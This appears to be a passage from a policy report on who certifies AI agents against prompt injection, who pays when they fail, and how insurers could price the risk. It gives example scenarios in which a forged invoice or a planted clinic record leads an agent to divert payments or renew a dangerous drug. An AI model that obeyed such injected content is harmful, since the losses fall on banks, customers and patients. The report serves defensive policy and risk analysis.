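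To find out where a particular task falls, the bank could replace the model with a hostile tester, who would have a day to do as much damage as possible using any output that the surrounding code would accept. The bank would record the loss in dollars, while a clinic could ask doctors to rate the possible injuries. The tester would soon run out of options when limited to renewals at an unchanged dose, but could keep finding worse summaries to write. The result wouldn't depend on the agent's foundation model, so it would remain valid after a model update.

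The limits are tight enough to certify if the worst damage an agent could do within them is acceptable. Otherwise, the bank also needs to know how often real injections cause serious damage despite its other safeguards. Ma and colleagues found that vague requests are easier to attack and note that people often leave details to the agent, so the bank should test the requests its staff actually make. It should report the money lost as well as the attack success rate, which counts an extra $1 the same as an extra $400.

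## Who would issue the certificate, and who pays when it is wrong?

A bank that has tested its invoice agent thoroughly still needs someone to sign off on the result. A manufacturer is responsible for its medical device, and a US broker's chief executive certifies its trading controls. Several schemes for AI agents exist or will soon take effect, but most examine how a company manages its AI, and few require anyone to test the agent by attacking it.

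| Scheme | Who signs | What the signature covers | Does it cover behaviour on untrusted content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | The system's provider | The system meets the Act's requirements | Yes, but with no set test or pass mark |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | The manufacturer, usually after an outside assessment | The same | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The organisation manages its AI as the standard requires | Only as one of many risks to manage |
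| AIUC-1 | An auditor | The company has the required controls and has tested the agent | Yes |
| California SB 813 | A verification organisation that the state has designated | Its own assessment of an AI system's risks | Only if the organisation chooses to test it |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor | The audit followed the law | Not directly |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | A large AI developer's compliance with the law | Not directly |

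### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to make them resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which would seem to include prompt injection. But it requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and sets no maximum attack success rate. The system's instructions must describe the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but a provider that tested only against published injections could still report a high level.

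Under the Act, software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, and its provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. If a bank built an agent that read applicants' letters and scored them, the bank would both examine the agent and sign off on it. The invoice agent would fall outside these rules, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Medical devices get more outside scrutiny. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, if device law already requires a review by a notified body (a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products), that body also checks the AI requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not after a change it planned and documented in the original assessment. A manufacturer could use this exemption much as it would use an FDA change control plan.

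None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the harmonised standards, which give providers a detailed way to comply. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard, providers that follow it may presume that they meet the matching requirement.

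That presumption helps the provider with regulators, but it doesn't stop an injured patient from suing. Under EU product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer may owe compensation if a defect injures someone. The rules don't cover money that a company's agent sends to a fraudster.

### Certifying the company or the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI, monitors it and corrects problems. An auditor could confirm that the bank had listed prompt injection as a risk and written a plan for it, then issue the certificate without anyone testing the agent with a hostile e-mail. Two banks could hold the same certificate even if attacks succeeded far more often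 against one bank's agent than the other's.

AIUC-1 is aimed at agents themselves. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works with insurers to cover agents' mistakes. An auditor reviews the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent, including with prompt injection. The applicant has to repeat the tests during the year to keep its certificate. The results are much closer to what a buyer of the invoice agent would want to know, but how much they reveal depends on who the testers are, how long they have and whether they adapt their attacks to the agent's defences.

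If a certificate is linked to insurance, the insurer has a reason to demand hard tests, because it pays if the agent fails. The start-up's interests are more mixed, since a company that wants many customers to adopt its standard has a reason not to fail too many of them.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits, but only for large developers of the most advanced models. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later. Each developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. The law also has rules on publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

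California's earlier law on these developers, which Illinois followed closely, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A diverted invoice payment falls far below those thresholds. A bank whose agent runs on an audited developer's model would learn something from the audit about how the developer manages extreme risks, but not how the bank's own agent handles a forged bill.

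On 9 September 2026, two more laws completed their passage in California. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, which the state must set up by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or carry out "covered" AI audits. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would be expected to impair their independence. The state can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules.

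Under AB 1405, the auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. The statement resembles the attestation an EU bank receives after a DORA test. An auditor could honestly sign it even if the agent failed every test, provided the report recorded the failures.

SB 813, the other law, lets the state designate auditors with particular expertise as "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so one organisation might spend weeks attacking an agent while another mostly reviews documents. Companies may pay the organisation that assesses them, but the payment can't depend on the result. Assessment is voluntary, and the state doesn't endorse any system that passes.

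In June 2026 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft under which a state commission would have published "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The final law doesn't include these standards, which will make it harder for a buyer to compare two organisations' assessments.

### What a certificate is worth in court

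According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an early draft of the bill, from March 2025, made certification an affirmative defence. A company could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a designated body had certified its system at the time. The defence didn't apply to intentional misconduct.

The argument for this protection is that companies have little reason to volunteer for a demanding test without something in return. The committee objected that liability gives companies a reason to take care, and that immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The state's attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's designation after a certified system caused significant harm, but this wouldn't have compensated anyone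 already hurt.

That draft would have been especially hard on people harmed through prompt injection. Suppose a certifier had approved the prescription agent in January, and in February someone planted a new injection in a clinic's records that made the agent renew a dangerous drug. The injured patient would probably have had no claim against the company, even if it had been careless about a weakness the certifier missed.

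Under the final law, an audit that meets an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The company can show a court that it paid for an independent audit, and the patient can reply that the auditor never tested documents from other clinics. A careful company therefore gets some credit for its audit, while a careless one has less to gain from a weak audit. The law also doesn't make a company liable just for failing to meet a standard.

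### NIST's inquiry and the proposed label

The US federal government hasn't chosen a certificate for agents. In early 2026, CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, launched an initiative on deploying agents securely and asked the public for information. In response, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute proposed a "nutrition label", ABA Banking Journal reports. Every agent would come with a standard set of facts for buyers to check, and riskier or more complex agents would need a further layer.

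FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* says the label would cover an agent's purpose, the data it depends on and its safeguards, without exposing sensitive details. The associations also asked for model designs showing how to monitor an agent and shut it down quickly before it does something risky.

A label could show how many strangers can write what an agent reads, which the FDA's and OCC's risk scales don't measure directly. The invoice agent's label might list incoming e-mail as a source that anyone can write to, name the limits that code enforces, and give the date and result of the last adaptive attack. Food labels are useful partly because a laboratory can check them. A bank would likewise need some way to confirm a supplier's label, such as an auditor's signature or permission to run its own tests.

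### Who bears the losses now

When a customer's agent sends money to the wrong place, the contract with the bank or broker usually puts the loss on the customer. Under the terms in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood says it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit these agents. By default, it asks customers to approve each trade, but *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. About 200,000 customers have opened these accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, according to the comparison site Finder.

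Banks have taken a similar position. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan Chase's terms will treat everything a customer's agent does as authorised by the customer, according to a legal update by the law firm Hunton, even though the bank doesn't allow outside agents to log in. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi holds customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent. Customers who use Citi's own AI tools face no extra liability. That distinction is reasonable as far as testing goes, because Citi can inspect only its own tools.

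These terms may not settle who pays. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that a bank's warning doesn't automatically override federal consumer protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, and consumers can't sign that protection away. But a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the login details to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

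Prompt injection doesn't fit this rule well. The customer gave the agent a password, but a stranger caused the payment, and the agent isn't a person. A bank would argue that the customer gave the agent access, while the customer would argue that nobody authorised a payment to a thief. Hunton reports that regulators have privately indicated the law may need clarifying.

The investor David Sacks, quoted in Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026), thinks banks should support agents that customers direct. He cites American Express, whose connection to Meta's assistant Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. A bank that offered such a connection could cap the losses, which would weaken its case for making the customer bear all of them. But Hunton notes that a customer who ignored a safe connection and handed over a password would look less reasonable in a dispute.

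#### What officials have proposed

Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, made the most specific proposal in April 2024. Britain's payments regulator had recently issued a rule requiring the customer's bank and the receiving bank to split the cost of repaying people tricked into sending money to a criminal. Hsu suggested dividing the loss equally among both banks and the AI platform when AI played a role in the fraud, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC’s Hsu suggests requiring banks, AI companies to reimburse customers for fraud* (2024). He called this a starting point for consideration, and he was mainly discussing criminals' use of AI to deceive people rather than attacks on AI agents themselves.

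More recent statements are less specific. FedScoop reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed exempting AI developers from liability and told lawmakers that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold developers liable for what they build. In November, a senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary at the Treasury, who should answer for a rogue agent's unauthorised transfer. She declined to take a position, citing "a lot of unanswered questions". Banks don't have a settled answer either. In June, a Bank Policy Institute witness urged regulators and Congress to consider what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

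Making developers liable would put losses on the companies that can improve a model for all its users. But a developer doesn't decide whether the bank's agent can pay $500 or $500,000. If the developer had to cover every loss, the bank would have less reason to set a low limit. Hsu's equal split would leave each party some reason to take care, though it ignores how much each could have done to prevent the loss.

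#### Suppliers and insurers

A bank that runs its own invoice agent has no customer to pass the loss to. If a prompt injection diverts $400 meant for a supplier, the bank still owes the supplier the full amount. It might try to recover the money from the model's vendor, but the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that pays $60,000 a year for its model and loses $600,000 would recover at most a tenth of the loss, and only if it could show that the vendor was at fault.

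Insurance may not fill the gap. The same article reports that since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. It doesn't report how many have done so. These policies mainly cover injuries and damage to other people's property, so a bank would normally claim for a diverted payment on its crime or cyber insurance anyway. The exclusion might matter more to a clinic or a device maker, although those also buy other kinds of cover. Whether an agent is covered depends on the wording of each policy.

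### How much failure is acceptable?

Deciding who pays leaves open how often an agent may fail. Some people would accept no successful attacks. Others would compare the agent with a human doing the same job, or accept any failure rate as long as somebody has insured the losses.

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told a banking conference that banks have to stop every fraudulent transaction, while fraudsters "just have to get one through", American Banker reports. This argument for zero tolerance is stronger for agents than for clerks, because an attacker can reuse a working injection against every bank that uses the same agent. For deadly errors, there is also a moral argument that nobody should agree in advance to a number of deaths.

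Banks don't prevent all fraud now. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but that isn't treated as a reason for banks to stop making payments. A regulator that required zero failures from an agent but not from the clerk it replaced might keep the more dangerous of the two. Requiring zero failures makes more sense for specific actions that code can block, such as dispensing a controlled drug. It's much harder to require for judgements, because even a careful doctor sometimes renews a prescription that should have stopped.

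Requiring an agent only to match a person avoids that double standard, because a clinic that rejects an agent less error-prone than its doctors ends up with more wrong renewals. To apply this test, the clinic has to know its doctors' error rate, and most employers have never measured anything like it.

The comparison should count the harm mistakes cause as well as their number. Suppose clerks misdirect 20 payments a year and lose $300 each time, or $6,000 in total. An agent that misdirects only two payments a year but loses $5,000 each time costs the bank $10,000. The agent's failure rate is a tenth of the clerks', but the bank loses more money.

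A fair comparison would also include attacks. The bank could send the same forged invoices to its clerks and its agent, and let the attackers change their approach after each failure. The agent might make fewer ordinary mistakes than the clerks but fall for far more attacks, or the reverse, since a clerk who is tired or afraid of the boss can be easy to pressure. Even if the results were equal, accountability would differ. A doctor who harms patients can lose their licence, but an agent can't be punished, so a named person or company would have to answer for the harm it causes.

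On the third view, a bank should be free to use an agent if an insurer will cover the losses and the agent is still worth using after the bank has paid the premium. This doesn't require everyone to agree on a failure rate. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to investigate weaknesses that a hired auditor might overlook. It can charge less for an agent with a low payment limit, or refuse to cover one with no limit.

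Insurance works better for invoices than for prescriptions, because it can repay a bank's $400 loss but can't restore a patient's life. A fully insured company may also take less care. And the person insured may not be the one harmed. For example, a policy that repays the bank doesn't help a customer whose contract makes them bear the loss.

Shared models create another difficulty for insurers. Suppose 1,000 banks each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000 through their agents. The expected total is

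$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1 \text{ million}$$

If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $2 million in well under 1 per cent of years, and an insurer can pay nearly all claims from premiums. If every bank's agent runs on the same model and the same injection compromises them all, the insurer may pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital and would charge more or cap its payout for any single cause.

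### The data an insurer would need

An insurer starts with the expected cost of claims, which is how often losses occur multiplied by their average size. For the invoice agent, the average size is fairly easy to bound because code caps the payments, but hardly anybody knows how often losses occur. If a successful attack costs $20,000 on average, the annual premium before expenses would be $10,000 with one such attack every two years and $400 with one every 50 years.

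To narrow that range, insurers would need to know how many agents are in use, what they can do and how much money they move, as well as the number of losses. A hundred reported thefts among 1,000 agents would indicate a much higher risk than a hundred among a million. Each report should give the amount lost, how long the attack went unnoticed, how much the victim recovered, which model the agent used and which limits were on. It should also record whether the same wording had worked elsewhere, since that shows how likely losses are to occur together. Reports of near misses would also help, because an attacker whose fraudulent payment was blocked by a spending limit had still taken control of the agent.

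By the same rule that applies to clean tests, 300 years of combined use without a loss would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than about one loss per 100 years of use. A thousand similar agents would accumulate 300 years of use in under four months. But if they all used the same model, they would share its weaknesses, so four months without a loss would be weak evidence that they could withstand the next injection.

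Public reports don't provide these figures, and existing contracts make the data harder to collect. Robinhood has many agentic accounts, but it doesn't monitor the agents, and its customers bear the losses. A customer may see only a bad trade and have no way to tell whether a planted news report caused it, and the broker has little financial reason to find out.
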